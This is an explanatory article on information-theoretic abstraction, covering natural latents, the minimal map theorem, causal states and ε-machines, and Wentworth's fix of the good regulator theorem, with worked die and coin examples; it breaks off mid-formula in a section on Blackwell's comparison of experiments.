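# Natural latents and information-theoretic abstraction: does what an agent must predict determine what it stores?

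## What does it mean for two agents to store the same thing?

Information-theoretic abstraction is the study of what an agent can discard from its data and still make the predictions it needs. The theory of natural latents, which the AI alignment researchers John Wentworth and David Lorell developed in the 2020s, belongs to this field. It deals with hidden variables, which are quantities that an agent never observes but adds to its model to explain what it does observe. The question behind both is whether two agents that make exactly the same predictions must also store the same information, or whether they can represent the world in unrelated ways.

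### Two models of one die

Suppose Alice and Bob watch the same series of die rolls and offer the same odds on every bet about it. In the essay *Why Care About Natural Latents?*, Alice believes that a single biased die produces the numbers, while Bob predicts them with a big, messy neural network. A network would match Alice's odds only roughly, so it helps to give Bob a simpler mechanism that matches them exactly.

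Alice thinks the die has a fixed but unknown bias, and she initially treats every possible bias as equally likely. Bob's model replaces the die and its bias with an urn that starts with six balls, numbered 1 to 6. At each step he draws a ball at random, reads its number, puts it back and adds a new ball with the same number.

Both agents give each face a chance of 1/6 on the first roll. If it comes up four, Bob's urn then holds seven balls, two of them fours, so he puts the chance of another four at 2/7. Alice shifts her belief towards dice that favour four, and when she averages over the possible biases, she also gets 2/7. After n rolls with k fours, both put the chance of a four at (k + 1)/(n + 6), and the same rule holds for every other face, so no bet on the rolls can distinguish them. For the sequence four, four, two, Bob multiplies 1/6 × 2/7 × 1/8 and gets 1/168, and Alice's average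 over biases is also 1/168.

This is an instance of de Finetti's theorem, which concerns infinite sequences that are exchangeable, meaning that their probability does not depend on the order of the outcomes. Any such sequence has the same probabilities as one produced by picking a bias at random and then making independent rolls with it. Nobody needs to have picked a bias, because exchangeability describes the agent's information and does not specify the physical mechanism. Fortini and Petrone illustrate this in *Exchangeability, prediction and predictive modeling in Bayesian statistics* (2024) with draws from an urn of unknown composition. The agent's predictions look as if somebody had sampled the composition at random, although nobody did.

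Alice and Bob store the same information in different notation. Between rolls, Bob has to remember the six counts that describe the contents of his urn. Alice has to remember her posterior, the probability distribution over biases given the rolls so far. The six counts determine that distribution and can be recovered from it. A third agent could write down every roll in order and make the same predictions, but it would store more. After two rolls, its notebook can be in 36 different states and Bob's urn in only 21, because the urn does not record which roll came first.

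The bias itself is a harder case, because it is explicit in Alice's model but only implicit in Bob's. As *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* (2023) explains, de Finetti's theorem implies that the observed frequencies in such a sequence converge to a limit. The share of fours in Bob's urn also converges, and his uncertainty about its limit is exactly Alice's uncertainty about how often her die shows a four.

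### Quine's problem

Two models can agree on every prediction that anyone could test and still have radically different internal structures. This is what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* calls "contrastive" underdetermination, in which the evidence that confirms one theory confirms a rival just as well. The American philosopher W. V. O. Quine made the general worry famous, and *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) starts from it.

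Quine held that two texts can contradict each other and still express the same theory. For example, if you swap the words "electron" and "molecule" throughout a physics textbook, the new book affirms things about "electrons" that the old one denies, but only the wording of the theory has changed. Quine's thesis was that every theory also has a rival that no such rewording can reconcile with it, and in 1975 he left open whether this is true. Johannesson (2022), in *Quine's Underdetermination Thesis*, proved it for all consistent theories that have axioms a computer could list and postulate infinitely many theoretical entities.

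Johannesson's proof concerns theories that are sets of logical sentences, and it puts no limit on how wasteful or contrived the rival theory may be. It is therefore weaker evidence than it first seems against the idea that prediction determines what an agent stores. An agent has less freedom in what it stores if its memory is finite or its hidden variables have to do a particular job. The useful question is then which extra requirements remove that freedom, and stating it precisely requires a measure of how much one variable reveals about another.

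### Measuring information

Entropy measures uncertainty. For a variable X whose values x have probabilities p(x), it is

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x),

in bits. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit and a fair die log₂ 6, or about 2.585 bits.

Conditional entropy, H(Y|X), is the average uncertainty about Y that remains once X is known. For example, let X be the roll of a fair die and Y its parity, odd or even. The roll determines the parity, so H(Y|X) = 0. If only the parity is known, three faces are equally likely, so H(X|Y) = log₂ 3, or about 1.585 bits. In general, H(Y|X) = 0 means that Y is a function of X.

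*Regularities Unseen, Randomness Observed* describes mutual information, I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y), as the "average reduction of uncertainty" about one variable from knowing the other. The mutual information between the roll and its parity is 2.585 − 1.585 = 1 bit.

A bag of two dice illustrates conditional independence. Die A shows a six half the time, and die B shows a six one time in ten. Someone draws a die at random and rolls it twice. The chance of a six is 0.3 on either roll, but the chance of two sixes is 0.13 rather than 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, because a six on the first roll is evidence that the die is A. The rolls share about 0.025 bits of mutual information. Once an observer knows which die it is, the first roll gives no further information about the second, so the rolls are independent given the die.

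The last tool is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far a distribution Q is from a distribution P:

D(P‖Q) = Σ p(x) log₂ (p(x)/q(x)).

The divergence is zero only when the two distributions are the same. If a coin is fair and a model gives heads a probability of 3/4, the divergence is about 0.21 bits. Swapping the two distributions gives about 0.19 bits, so the divergence is not a distance in the ordinary sense.

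Wentworth and Lorell measure how badly a condition fails by the KL divergence between the actual distribution and the one the condition would imply. This divergence is the approximation error, ε. Someone who treats the two rolls from the bag as independent makes an error of 0.025 bits. This equals the mutual information between the rolls, because mutual information is the divergence between a joint distribution and the product of its marginals. For the condition "Y is a function of X", the error is exactly H(Y|X).

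### The same up to relabelling

Two variables are isomorphic if each is a function of the other, that is, if H(Y|X) = 0 and H(X|Y) = 0. A summary of data divides the possible data into groups, where everything in a group produces the same output. This division is the partition that the summary induces. Two summaries are isomorphic when they induce the same partition, even if the groups have different labels.

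Two summaries of a die roll hold the same information if they group the faces in the same way, even if their outputs look different. The word "odd" or "even", the remainder after division by 2, and the payoff of a one-dollar bet on an even number all split the faces into {1, 3, 5} and {2, 4, 6}. A summary that reports "low" or "high" splits them into {1, 2, 3} and {4, 5, 6}. It also holds exactly 1 bit, but of different information. Someone who knows only that the roll was low still lacks 0.92 bits of information about whether it was odd or even.

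Treating information as a partition goes back to Claude Shannon. *Some new insights into information decomposition in complex systems* (2015) recounts that he also ordered variables this way, calling Y richer than X if H(X|Y) = 0, that is, if Y's partition is at least as fine as X's. Lang and colleagues show in *Information Decomposition Diagrams Applied beyond Shannon Entropy* (2022) that, for discrete variables, classes of isomorphic variables are essentially the same thing as partitions. *A Group-Theoretic Approach to Computational Abstraction* (2018) compares isomorphic variables to faithful translations of one message into English, French or a code.

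By this standard, Alice's posterior and Bob's urn are the same summary, since both group possible histories by the same six counts. The notebook distinguishes histories that they group together, so it is isomorphic to neither, although its owner predicts no better. Perfect prediction is therefore not enough to determine a unique summary. The natural way to rule out the notebook is to require the summary to be as small as possible.

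### What a latent is

So far the agents have been summarising data. Often they do something else as well: they explain it. The variables whose values they predict and agree about are the observables, X1 and X2 in the simplest case. A latent is a further variable Λ that an agent adds to its model, such as the choice of die in the bag. The full model is then a joint distribution, which always factors as

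P(X, Λ) = P(X) · P(Λ|X).

If two agents agree on the observables X, they have the same P(X). Their explanations can then differ only in P(Λ|X), the probability of each value of the latent Λ given the data, so defining a latent means specifying that distribution.

Two agents can make the same predictions about two rolls while believing that the bag contains different dice. Alice believes in dice A and B as above. Bob believes the bag contains dice C and D. Die C shows a six 70% of the time and is drawn with probability 0.2, while die D shows a six 20% of the time and is drawn with probability 0.8. Suppose the drawn die is rolled twice and the agents predict only whether each roll is a six. Bob's probability of a six on each roll is 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.3, and his probability of two sixes is 0.2 × 0.49 + 0.8 × 0.04 = 0.13. Both equal Alice's, and together they determine the probability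 of every outcome.

| | Alice's bag | Bob's bag |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of each die | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.2 and 0.8 |
| Chance of a six with each die | 0.5 and 0.1 | 0.7 and 0.2 |
| Chance of a six on one roll | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Chance of two sixes in two rolls | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Belief in the more loaded die after two sixes | 96% | 75% |
| Chance of three sixes in three rolls | 0.063 | 0.075 |

In both models the rolls are independent given the die, so both latents explain the data completely. Relabelling cannot turn one latent into the other, because it doesn't change probabilities, and one latent splits 50–50 while the other splits 20–80. This is a small example of Quine's problem, and the latents differ in more than wording.

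A third roll would end the agreement, as the bottom row shows. Any agreement is about particular observables, and Wentworth and Lorell allow their two agents to disagree about anything else. Even an endless series of rolls would not fully determine what Bob stores, because he could add an irrelevant coin flip to his latent. The new latent would explain the rolls just as well and hold one more bit.

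### Where the question came from

Wentworth began publishing on abstraction in 2019, in a series of posts on the forum LessWrong. His motive was AI alignment, the problem of building AI systems that do what people want. People care about trees and friends, not quantum fields, so an AI system that serves them needs some counterpart of those concepts. Checking that it has one requires finding that counterpart among the system's internal variables.

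In *Alignment By Default* (August 2020), Wentworth observed that a system can predict well without containing an identifiable counterpart to a concept such as "tree". A simulation of every molecule in a forest would predict everything about its trees, but nothing in the simulation would identify which part is a tree. Yet neural networks trained only to predict often contain a single neuron, or a single direction among a few neurons, that responds to trees. Wentworth explained that real systems are too limited to pass every detail around, so they have to work with summaries, and many of them would arrive at "tree" as one of those summaries.

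This became the natural abstraction hypothesis, which Wentworth set out in April 2021 in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*. It makes three claims. The first, abstractability, is that for most physical systems, a summary with far fewer numbers than a full description is enough to predict the system's distant effects. For example, a gear contains an enormous number of atoms, but you only need its angle of rotation to predict how the gearbox behaves. The second, convergence, is that many different kinds of mind learn and use approximately the same summaries. The third, human-compatibility, is that these summaries are the concepts people use in everyday thought and language.

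This section covers only convergence. Wentworth regarded abstractability and human-compatibility as empirical matters, and convergence as "a more mathematical claim" that would ideally rest on theorems, with experiments to help find out which ones. Critics doubt, among other things, that the definitions still hold under a different choice of variables. Some of the three claims could also hold without the others. For example, two machines might converge on a summary that no human language has a word for.

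The convergence claim is too vague to prove because it does not specify what the agents need their summaries for. There are three ways to make it precise, and the die example fits all of them.

Suppose first that Alice knows somebody will ask her, after ten rolls, for the odds that the next one is a six. She only needs to remember the number of sixes so far, which has 11 possible values, while there are more than 60 million possible sequences of rolls. *Public Static*, Wentworth's June 2020 overview of the theory, begins with this case, in which one fixes a set of queries and keeps exactly the information relevant to them.

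Now suppose the bet could be on any face, and Alice learns which one only after she has lost access to the data. The number of sixes is no longer enough. She needs all six counts, which can take 3,003 different combinations of values after ten rolls. How much an agent has to store therefore depends on the range of tasks it might face, and if that range is wide enough, it may need to store the whole posterior.

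The case of hidden variables is different because the bias of a die is not a summary of the rolls, and no finite number of rolls determines it exactly. Wentworth and Lorell ask when Alice can be certain that her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever latent Bob has chosen to explain the same observables. They answer that she can be when her latent is natural, meaning that the observables are independent of each other given the latent, and that the latent can be determined from either observable alone.

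## If the question is fixed in advance, is the smallest lossless summary unique?

In the die example, Alice knew that somebody would ask her about sixes, so she could forget everything except how many she had seen. By the minimal map theorem, the smallest lossless summary for a given question is unique up to relabelling, and it is the posterior. Another agent with the same task therefore could not save as much memory by keeping different information.

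Let Q be the target, the quantity the agent must answer questions about, and let X be the data. A summary g(X) is lossless if it has as much mutual information with the target as the data do, so that I(Q; g(X)) = I(Q; X). The posterior P[Q|X] is a summary because the data determine it. If Q is a yes-or-no question, the posterior is a single number, the probability of "yes". The theorem is that the posterior is lossless and can be computed from any other lossless summary.

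### Three flips of a coin

Suppose a coin lands heads with probability 0.2 or 0.8, and both biases are equally likely at the start. An agent flips it three times and wants to know whether it has the high bias. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of the high bias by 0.8/0.2 = 4, and each tail divides them by 4. Two heads and a tail, in any order, therefore make the odds 4 to 1, so the probability of the high bias is 4/5.

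| Sequences | Probability of the group | Posterior for the high bias |
|---|---|---|
| TTT | 0.26 | 1/65 |
| HTT, THT, TTH | 0.24 | 1/5 |
| HHT, HTH, THH | 0.24 | 4/5 |
| HHH | 0.26 | 64/65 |

The full record of the flips has an entropy of about 2.76 bits, and the posterior has about 2.00. The other 0.76 bits describe the order of the flips, which is useless for finding the bias.

The flips provide only about 0.59 bits of information about the bias, much less than the 2.00 bits the agent has to store, because 4/5 and 64/65 favour the same bias and differ only in how strongly they favour it. The agent could halve its storage by remembering only whether heads or tails came up more often, and it would lose just an eighth of the information about the bias. But it would then put the probability of the high bias at about 90% after any majority of heads, when the data support either 80% or 98%.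 The theorem covers only lossless summaries, and a summary that loses a little information can take much less storage.

### The proof

To see that the posterior is lossless, imagine that the agent writes it down and then loses the data. If the note reads 4/5, the sequence was HHT, HTH or THH. Each of these would justify a probability of 4/5 on its own, so their average is also 4/5. The same holds for any target, because all the data that are consistent with a given posterior lead to that posterior:

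P[Q | P[Q|X]] = P[Q|X].

The agent is therefore exactly as uncertain about Q with the note as with the data, which means the note keeps all of the data's information about Q.

The other half of the proof uses the data processing inequality, I(Q; g(X)) ≤ I(Q; X). Nobody can gain information about the target just by processing the data. The gap between the two sides is an average of KL divergences:

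I(Q; X) − I(Q; g(X)) = Σ p(x) · D( P[Q|X = x] ‖ P[Q|g(X) = g(x)] ).

Each term compares what the agent would believe with all the data to what it would believe with only the summary. No divergence is negative, so the gap is zero only if every term is zero. A lossless summary must therefore satisfy

P[Q|X = x] = P[Q|g(X) = g(x)]

for every x that can occur. The right-hand side depends on the data only through g(x), so anyone who knows g(x) can work out the posterior.

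A lossless summary can split a group of data that share a posterior, but it can't merge two groups with different posteriors. The majority rule breaks this condition because it groups HHH with HHT, which has a different posterior.

Uniqueness follows from one more line. Since the posterior is a function of g(X),

H(g(X)) = H(P[Q|X]) + H(g(X) | P[Q|X]).

The last term is the information g stores beyond the posterior, such as the 0.76 bits about the order of the flips. If g is as small as the posterior, this term is zero. Each summary is then a function of the other, so they are isomorphic.

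The argument still works if the agent adds random noise to its memory, as long as the noise is independent of the target once the data are known. This condition will matter for machines that generate a sequence instead of predicting it.

### The same summary without a prior

Classical statistics gives the same partition through the concept of a minimal sufficient statistic. A summary T is sufficient for Q if, once T is known, the remaining details of the data have the same probabilities under every value of Q. In the coin example, the number of heads is sufficient because, given two heads, each of the three possible orders has probability 1/3 under either bias. *Computational Mechanics* (Shalizi and Crutchfield, 1999) defines a minimal sufficient statistic as one that is a function of every other sufficient statistic.

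The likelihood function is such a statistic, if we ignore constant factors. For data x, it lists the probability P(x|q) of the data under each value q of the target. For HHT, it is 0.128 under the high bias and 0.032 under the low one. If T is sufficient, the likelihood splits into two factors:

P(x|q) = P(x|T(x)) · P(T(x)|q).

The first factor doesn't depend on q, so two sets of data with the same value of T have proportional likelihood functions. If we group together all data whose likelihood functions are proportional, the relative probabilities of the data within each group are the same for every q, so the grouping is itself sufficient.

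Bayes' rule connects this to the posterior:

P(q|x) = P(q) · P(x|q) / P(x).

Dividing by P(x) cancels any constant factor in the likelihood. If the prior P(q) is positive for every q, two sets of data have the same posterior exactly when their likelihood functions are proportional. For example, if a coin's probability of heads is either 0.8 or 0.2, a single head has likelihoods of 0.8 and 0.2. A sequence of two heads and one tail has likelihoods of 0.128 and 0.032, which are in the same ratio. If the number of flips were one or three for reasons unrelated to the bias, an agent would not need to remember how many it saw.

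### Does the posterior also contain the prior?

One objection is that the posterior depends on the agent's prior as well as the data, so it is not purely a summary of the data. The average of all possible posteriors, weighted by their probabilities, equals the prior.

Suppose a second agent gives the high bias a prior probability of 1/10. Its four posteriors are 1/577, 1/37, 4/13 and 64/73, and none of them matches the first agent's. But the eight sequences fall into the same four groups. Dividing the first agent's posterior odds by 9 gives the second agent's.

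The prior also affects how much storage the posterior takes on average. The second agent expects mostly tails, so the entropy of its posterior is about 1.66 bits instead of 2.00. The prior itself takes up none of this storage, because it is part of the agent's model and doesn't vary with the data. But the agent still needs the prior to turn a memory of "two heads" into a probability for the high bias.

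So two agents can disagree about every bet and still store the same information, but only if they agree about what is possible. If an agent gives the high bias a probability of exactly zero, no sequence of flips can change that, so all eight sequences lead to the same posterior and the agent stores nothing.

In a less extreme case, an agent also considers a third kind of coin, one that always alternates between heads and tails. Such a coin could produce HTH but not HHT, so the agent must now distinguish the two sequences, and it needs six groups instead of four. Even if it thinks the chance of an alternating coin is one in a billion, its storage rises from 2.00 to 2.44 bits. This is why the comparison between agents requires priors with full support, meaning that every value of the target has a positive probability. The smallest exactly lossless summary can therefore change abruptly when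 the agent's beliefs barely change.

### What the agent can still choose

The theorem determines the partition but not the labels. An agent could store the number of heads, the probability of the high bias, the logarithm of the odds, or one of four colours. Counting heads lets the agent update its memory by adding one, while an arbitrary code might require a lookup table. Someone inspecting the memory might also find one code easy to read and another indecipherable.

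Physics has an example of this freedom. A macrostate of a gas is a group of microscopic arrangements that give the same large-scale measurements. Shalizi and Moore point out in *What Is a Macrostate?* that for an ideal gas with a constant number of molecules, pressure and volume define the same macrostates as temperature and entropy.

The agent can also choose what to predict, and a different target will generally produce a different partition. For an agent watching a sequence unfold, the most demanding target in the sequence is everything still to come.

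### When the question is the whole future

Shalizi and Crutchfield's theory, computational mechanics, concerns processes that produce an endless sequence of symbols. They assume the process is stationary, meaning its statistics do not change over time. The data are the entire past, and the target is the entire future.

Two pasts belong to the same causal state if they give the same probabilities to every possible future. This is the partition by posterior again, with the future in place of Q. Shalizi and Crutchfield prove that the causal state predicts futures of any length as well as the full past does, so it is a sufficient statistic. They also prove that any other set of states that predicts equally well must subdivide the causal states, so it can't have lower entropy. If it has the same entropy, it is isomorphic to the causal states, except perhaps on a set of pasts with total probability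 zero. This exception is possible because there can be infinitely many pasts, and it makes no difference to any prediction.

An agent can also update causal states without looking back at earlier symbols, which may not be possible with a summary for a single question. If two pasts are in the same causal state and the same symbol follows both, the extended pasts also share a state. Otherwise, the original pasts would have given different probabilities for some future that begins with that symbol. The agent can therefore keep only the current state and work out the next one from each new symbol. Models with this property are called unifilar. The causal states and their transition probabilities form the ε-machine. According to *Divergent Predictive States* (2021), the ε-machine has the fewest states and the lowest state entropy of any unifilar model of a process.

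An agent needs to store more about the repeating sequence 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 1 to predict its whole future than to predict only the next symbol. For the next symbol alone, it can merge the two positions where a 0 comes next and store about 0.92 bits. But after seeing that 0, it can't tell whether another 0 or a 1 will follow. To keep predicting, it has to distinguish all three positions, which takes log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits.

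These results depend on strong assumptions: the agent knows the exact probabilities, time and symbols are discrete, and the agent can use only the past of the process. Shalizi and Crutchfield expected many of the results to carry over to continuous values, though this would need more advanced mathematics.

The summary is also unique only relative to what the agent observes. Shalizi and Moore argue that good macrostates are causal states, and that these are partly subjective because observers choose which quantities to measure. The system's dynamics then determine the coarsest set of states that predicts those quantities as well as possible.

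### The golden mean process

The golden mean process produces sequences of 0s and 1s in which two 0s never occur in a row. After a 1, the next symbol is equally likely to be a 0 or a 1. After a 0, it is always a 1.

All pasts that end in 1 give the same probabilities for the future, and so do all pasts that end in 0, so there are two causal states. Crutchfield and Jurgens (2025), in *Agentic Information Theory*, give their probabilities as 2/3 and 1/3. The entropy of the causal states, which computational mechanics calls the statistical complexity Cμ, is therefore

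Cμ = −(2/3) log₂ (2/3) − (1/3) log₂ (1/3) ≈ 0.918 bits.

An agent has to store this much on average to predict the process. The amount of information that the past actually shares with the future is called the excess entropy, E. In this process the next symbol depends only on the last one, and for such processes Shalizi and Moore give the formula Cμ = E + hμ. Here hμ is the entropy rate, the average uncertainty about the next symbol for someone who knows the past. That uncertainty is 1 bit after a 1 and zero after a 0, so hμ is 2/3 of a bit and

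E ≈ 0.918 − 0.667 ≈ 0.252 bits.

Crutchfield and Jurgens put the excess entropy at 0.918 bits too, but this looks like a slip, because it contradicts the formula.

The agent thus stores 0.918 bits to gain 0.252 bits of information about the future. If the next symbol is a 0, the agent must have been in the state "last symbol was 1". If the next symbol is a 1, which happens two-thirds of the time, the agent is equally likely to have been in either state. Knowing the future therefore leaves an average of 2/3 of a bit of uncertainty about what the agent had stored, which accounts for the difference.

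Jurgens and Crutchfield (2025), in *Taxonomy of Prediction*, call this difference, Cμ − E, the crypticity of the process. They add that for processes generated by hidden Markov models, which are machines whose internal states an observer can't see, Cμ is typically infinite even when E is finite. So an agent may have to remember far more information than passes from the past to the future.

### A generator can be smaller than a predictor

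A machine that only has to produce a sequence with the right probabilities can sometimes use less memory than an agent that has to predict it. For example, if a coin repeats its last result 60% of the time, an agent has to remember that result to predict the next one. The result is heads or tails with equal probability, so remembering it takes 1 bit.

Ruebeck, James and colleagues (2017), in *Prediction and Generation of Binary Markov Processes*, worked out the smallest generator for every process with two symbols in which each symbol depends only on the one before. For this coin, their formulas give a machine with two hidden states, which we can call "loose" and "stuck":

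- In the loose state, the machine produces heads 40% of the time and tails 60%. In the stuck state, it always produces heads.
- After tails, the machine always goes to the loose state. After heads, it goes to the stuck state with probability 1/3 and to the loose state otherwise.

The chance of heads after heads is then 1/3 + 2/3 × 0.4 = 0.6, and the chance of heads after tails is 0.4, as required. The machine is in the stuck state one-sixth of the time, so its state has an entropy of about 0.65 bits.

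This smaller memory doesn't contradict the theorem, because it violates the condition that any randomness in memory be independent of the target given the data. After heads, the machine chooses at random between its two states, and that choice affects the next flip. Its state therefore contains information about the future that the past doesn't contain.

An agent that has seen only the past can't know which state the machine chose. If it made its own random choice between "loose" and "stuck", then after a third of all heads it would predict another head with certainty, when the correct probability after heads is always 60%. It does best by assigning "stuck" a probability of 1/3 after heads and zero after tails. These two beliefs correspond to the causal states and are equally common, so the agent needs 1 bit to remember which one it holds. Researchers have since looked for beliefs of this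 kind inside trained neural networks.

*Some comments on computational mechanics, complexity measures, and all that* (2017) makes a similar point against a proposal to forecast with such smaller models. The models would allow optimal forecasts with less complexity, but only if the forecaster received extra information about the hidden states.

*Spectral Simplicity of Apparent Complexity, Part I* (2017) gives the general order: the information shared between past and future is at most the memory needed to generate the process, which is at most the memory needed to predict it. The formulas from Ruebeck and colleagues give these values, in bits:

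| Process | Shared between past and future | Needed to generate | Needed to predict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Golden mean | 0.252 | 0.918 | 0.918 |
| Coin that repeats 60% of the time | 0.029 | 0.650 | 1 |
| Coin that repeats 51% of the time | 0.0003 | 0.139 | 1 |
| Fair coin | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The golden mean process takes as much memory to generate as to predict. For the repeating coin, the gap between the two grows as the coin gets closer to fair, because a predictor needs a full bit to track even the slightest dependence on the last flip. At exactly 50%, the two causal states merge and the memory needed drops to zero, the same kind of jump as with the one-in-a-billion alternating coin.

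The gap can be infinite. *Optimality and Complexity in Measured Quantum-State Stochastic Processes* (2022) describes processes that a finite-state machine can generate but no finite-state unifilar machine can predict.

Generators are also harder to find than predictors. Causal states can be constructed directly from their definition, but *Ideal stochastic process modeling with post-quantum quasiprobabilistic theories* (2024) reports that there is no systematic way to find the smallest generator, whose size is known only in selected cases. The meaning of "smallest" is also less clear. An earlier generator for the repeating coin has three states, one more than the ε-machine, but at 60% it has a smaller average memory, with an entropy of about 0.92 bits.

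The smallest generator doesn't have to be unique either. Ruebeck and colleagues found that a coin that switches sides three-quarters of the time has two smallest generators, which have the same entropy but are not isomorphic. The coin that repeats 60% of the time also has two. One is the machine above, which sometimes gets stuck on heads, and the other is its mirror image, which sometimes gets stuck on tails. Both produce the same sequences with the same probabilities, and both need 0.65 bits. But no relabelling can turn one hidden state into the other, because the first machine is stuck only between two heads and the second only between two tails.

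## Must an agent that does not know its future task store the posterior?

The minimal map theorem assumes that the agent knows the question before the data arrive. Often an agent learns what it has to decide only later, when it can no longer look at the data. Such an agent must store the whole posterior if it always acts optimally, keeps as little information as possible, and might face a varied enough set of tasks. This result came from an attempt to fix a well-known theorem in cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things.

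### The good regulator theorem

*Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* (Conant and Ashby, 1970) is about regulators, which respond to a changing system to keep some outcome steady. The system is in state S, the regulator responds with R, and S and R together determine the outcome Z. Conant and Ashby called regulation successful if the entropy of Z is as low as possible. They concluded that any regulator that is as successful and as simple as possible must be isomorphic to the system, and that model-making had therefore gone "from optional to compulsory", even for the brain.

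Conant and Ashby proved only that the simplest optimal regulator always responds to the same state in the same way, so H(R|S) = 0. Suppose that in some state the regulator picks at random between two responses. If the responses lead to different outcomes, the regulator could lower the entropy by favouring whichever outcome is already more common, so it isn't optimal. If they lead to the same outcome, the random choice achieves nothing, and Conant and Ashby count it as unnecessary complexity. An isomorphism also requires H(S|R) = 0, which doesn't follow.

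For example, let S be the roll of a die, and let the regulator choose any whole number R from 0 to 5. If the outcome is the sum S + R, the best response is 6 − S, which keeps the outcome at 6 and reveals the roll. If the outcome is the product S × R, the best response is always 0, which reveals nothing about the roll. The theorem covers both regulators, but only the first is isomorphic to the system. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) object to the theorem in *General agents contain world models* because a regulator that always does the same thing would count as a model.

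Another problem, which Wentworth pointed out in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021), is that the proof assumes the regulator observes S directly. An identity function, which just copies S to its output, would then count as a "model" of an arbitrarily complex system, although it doesn't have to work anything out.

### From data to a decision

Wentworth first changed the set-up so that the regulator sees only data X, from which it has to infer S. He also replaced low entropy with high expected utility. For data x, the regulator now chooses the response r that maximises

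Σ P(s|x) · u(s, r),

where the sum runs over the possible states s, and u(s, r) is the utility of response r in state s. The data affect this sum only through the posterior P(S|X = x). If two sets of data lead to the same posterior, the same response is best for both. An optimal regulator with no needless variation therefore chooses its response as a function of the posterior.

Wentworth did not know whether this also holds for a regulator that minimises entropy. A regulator that maximises utility can choose its response to each observation separately, but when the goal is to minimise entropy, the best response to one observation depends on what the regulator does after the others. For example, if it can't avoid outcome A after a red signal, it should also aim for A after a green one, because that makes the outcome more predictable overall.

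*A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2025) proves the entropy version and also allows randomness in the outcome. The proof uses the concavity of entropy: the entropy of a mixture of two distributions is at least the average of their entropies. A regulator that responds to the same posterior in different ways at different times mixes two distributions of outcomes. It would do at least as well if it always chose the better response.

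Both results are about the regulator's behaviour, as the 2025 post stresses, and do not determine what happens inside it. The coin from the last section lands heads with probability 0.2 or 0.8. To bet on the bias at even odds after three flips, a regulator only has to check whether heads or tails came up more often. It makes the same choices as a regulator that computes the posterior, but doesn't need to store a probability.

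### Adding a memory

Wentworth's main repair gives the regulator a memory and splits its information into two rounds:

1. The data X arrive.
2. The agent keeps a summary M of the data and loses the rest.
3. Later data Y arrive and determine which task the agent faces.
4. The agent chooses an action using only M and Y.

An action's payoff depends on the task and the system state S, but not directly on X. For simplicity, suppose that Y picks the task at random and gives no information about S. The agent's strategy specifies what it would do in each task. Wentworth assumes that each x has exactly one optimal strategy. He calls the set of tasks sufficiently rich if, for any two different posteriors that can occur, at least one task has different optimal actions under them. Under these conditions, the smallest M that allows optimal decisions is isomorphic to the posterior over S.

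To prove this, suppose first that x and x′ lead to the same posterior. The agent then faces the same problem after x as after x′, whatever the task, so the optimal strategy is the same. If M distinguished between x and x′, the agent could merge the two cases, store less and do just as well. The smallest M therefore doesn't distinguish them.

Now suppose x and x′ lead to different posteriors. Because the tasks are rich, at least one task requires different actions after x and x′. If M were the same in both cases, the agent would take the same action in that task both times and be wrong at least once. M must therefore differ between x and x′.

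So M groups the data exactly as the posterior does. The minimal map theorem gives the same partition but assumes the summary is lossless, whereas here losslessness follows from the need to make good decisions.

### Three bets on a coin

After three flips of the coin, the posterior probability of the high bias has four possible values. Suppose someone will offer the agent a ticket that pays one dollar if the coin has the high bias. The agent learns the price only after it has lost its record of the flips. It should buy the ticket if its probability of the high bias is above the price.

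| Heads | Posterior | Buy at 10 cents? | Buy at 50 cents? | Buy at 90 cents? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/65 | No | No | No |
| 1 | 1/5 | Yes | No | No |
| 2 | 4/5 | Yes | Yes | No |
| 3 | 64/65 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

If the price is always 50 cents, the agent needs to remember only which side came up more often, which takes 1 bit. If all three prices are possible, no two rows of the table are the same, so the agent has to distinguish all four posteriors and store 2.00 bits.

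Three prices are enough here because one of them lies between each pair of neighbouring posteriors. A single task can also suffice if it offers enough actions. Suppose the agent has to state a probability that the bias is high, and its penalty is the squared difference between that probability and the truth (1 if the bias is high, 0 if not). Its best answer is then the posterior.

If there is more than one optimal strategy, the agent may not need to store the full posterior. Suppose the highest price is 80 cents instead of 90. After two heads, the posterior is 4/5, so buying and declining are equally good at that price. The agent can then treat two heads like three and buy in both cases. It stores only 1.5 bits and loses nothing on average. Wentworth writes that his conclusion still holds without a unique optimum, but that the proof is longer. However, the richness condition then has to be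 stronger: for any two posteriors, there must be a task in which no action is optimal under both.

### Blackwell's comparison of experiments

Statisticians had studied summaries that serve every decision long before this. In *Comparison of Experiments*, Blackwell (1951) compared sources of data, which he called experiments. One experiment is more informative than another if, in every decision problem, you can achieve any expected losses with it that you can achieve with the other. A summary of data is also an experiment in this sense.

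Some pairs of summaries can't be ranked this way, and the one with more information about the target can still lead to worse decisions in some tasks. Suppose one agent remembers only which side came up more often in three flips, and another remembers only whether all three were heads. The first has 0.52 bits of information about the bias and the second has 0.29. At a price of 50 cents, the first earns an average of 19.8 cents per offer and the second earns 12.6. At 90 cents, the first never buys, because the high bias is only 89.6% likely after a majority of heads. The second buys after three heads and earns an average of 2.2 cents per offer.

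Blackwell's theorem gives a test for whether two experiments can be ranked. One experiment is more informative than another exactly when you can imitate the second by processing the outcome of the first, possibly with added noise, without knowing the true state. QuantEcon's *Blackwell's Theorem on Comparing Experiments* calls this processing garbling. The 1951 paper proved that garbling never helps, and proved the converse for two possible states. Sherman and Stein then established the equivalence for experiments with finitely many outcomes, and *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1953) removed that restriction.

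Blackwell also put every experiment into a standard form. For each outcome, he took its probability under each state and divided it by the sum of its probabilities under all states. The result is the posterior of an agent that starts with equal probabilities for all states. He proved that the standard experiment allows the same losses as the original in every decision problem.

A formula in *Notes on Blackwell Dominance with Only Two States of the World* makes the reason clear. The value V of a signal in a decision problem is

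V = Σ p(s) · v(μ(s)),

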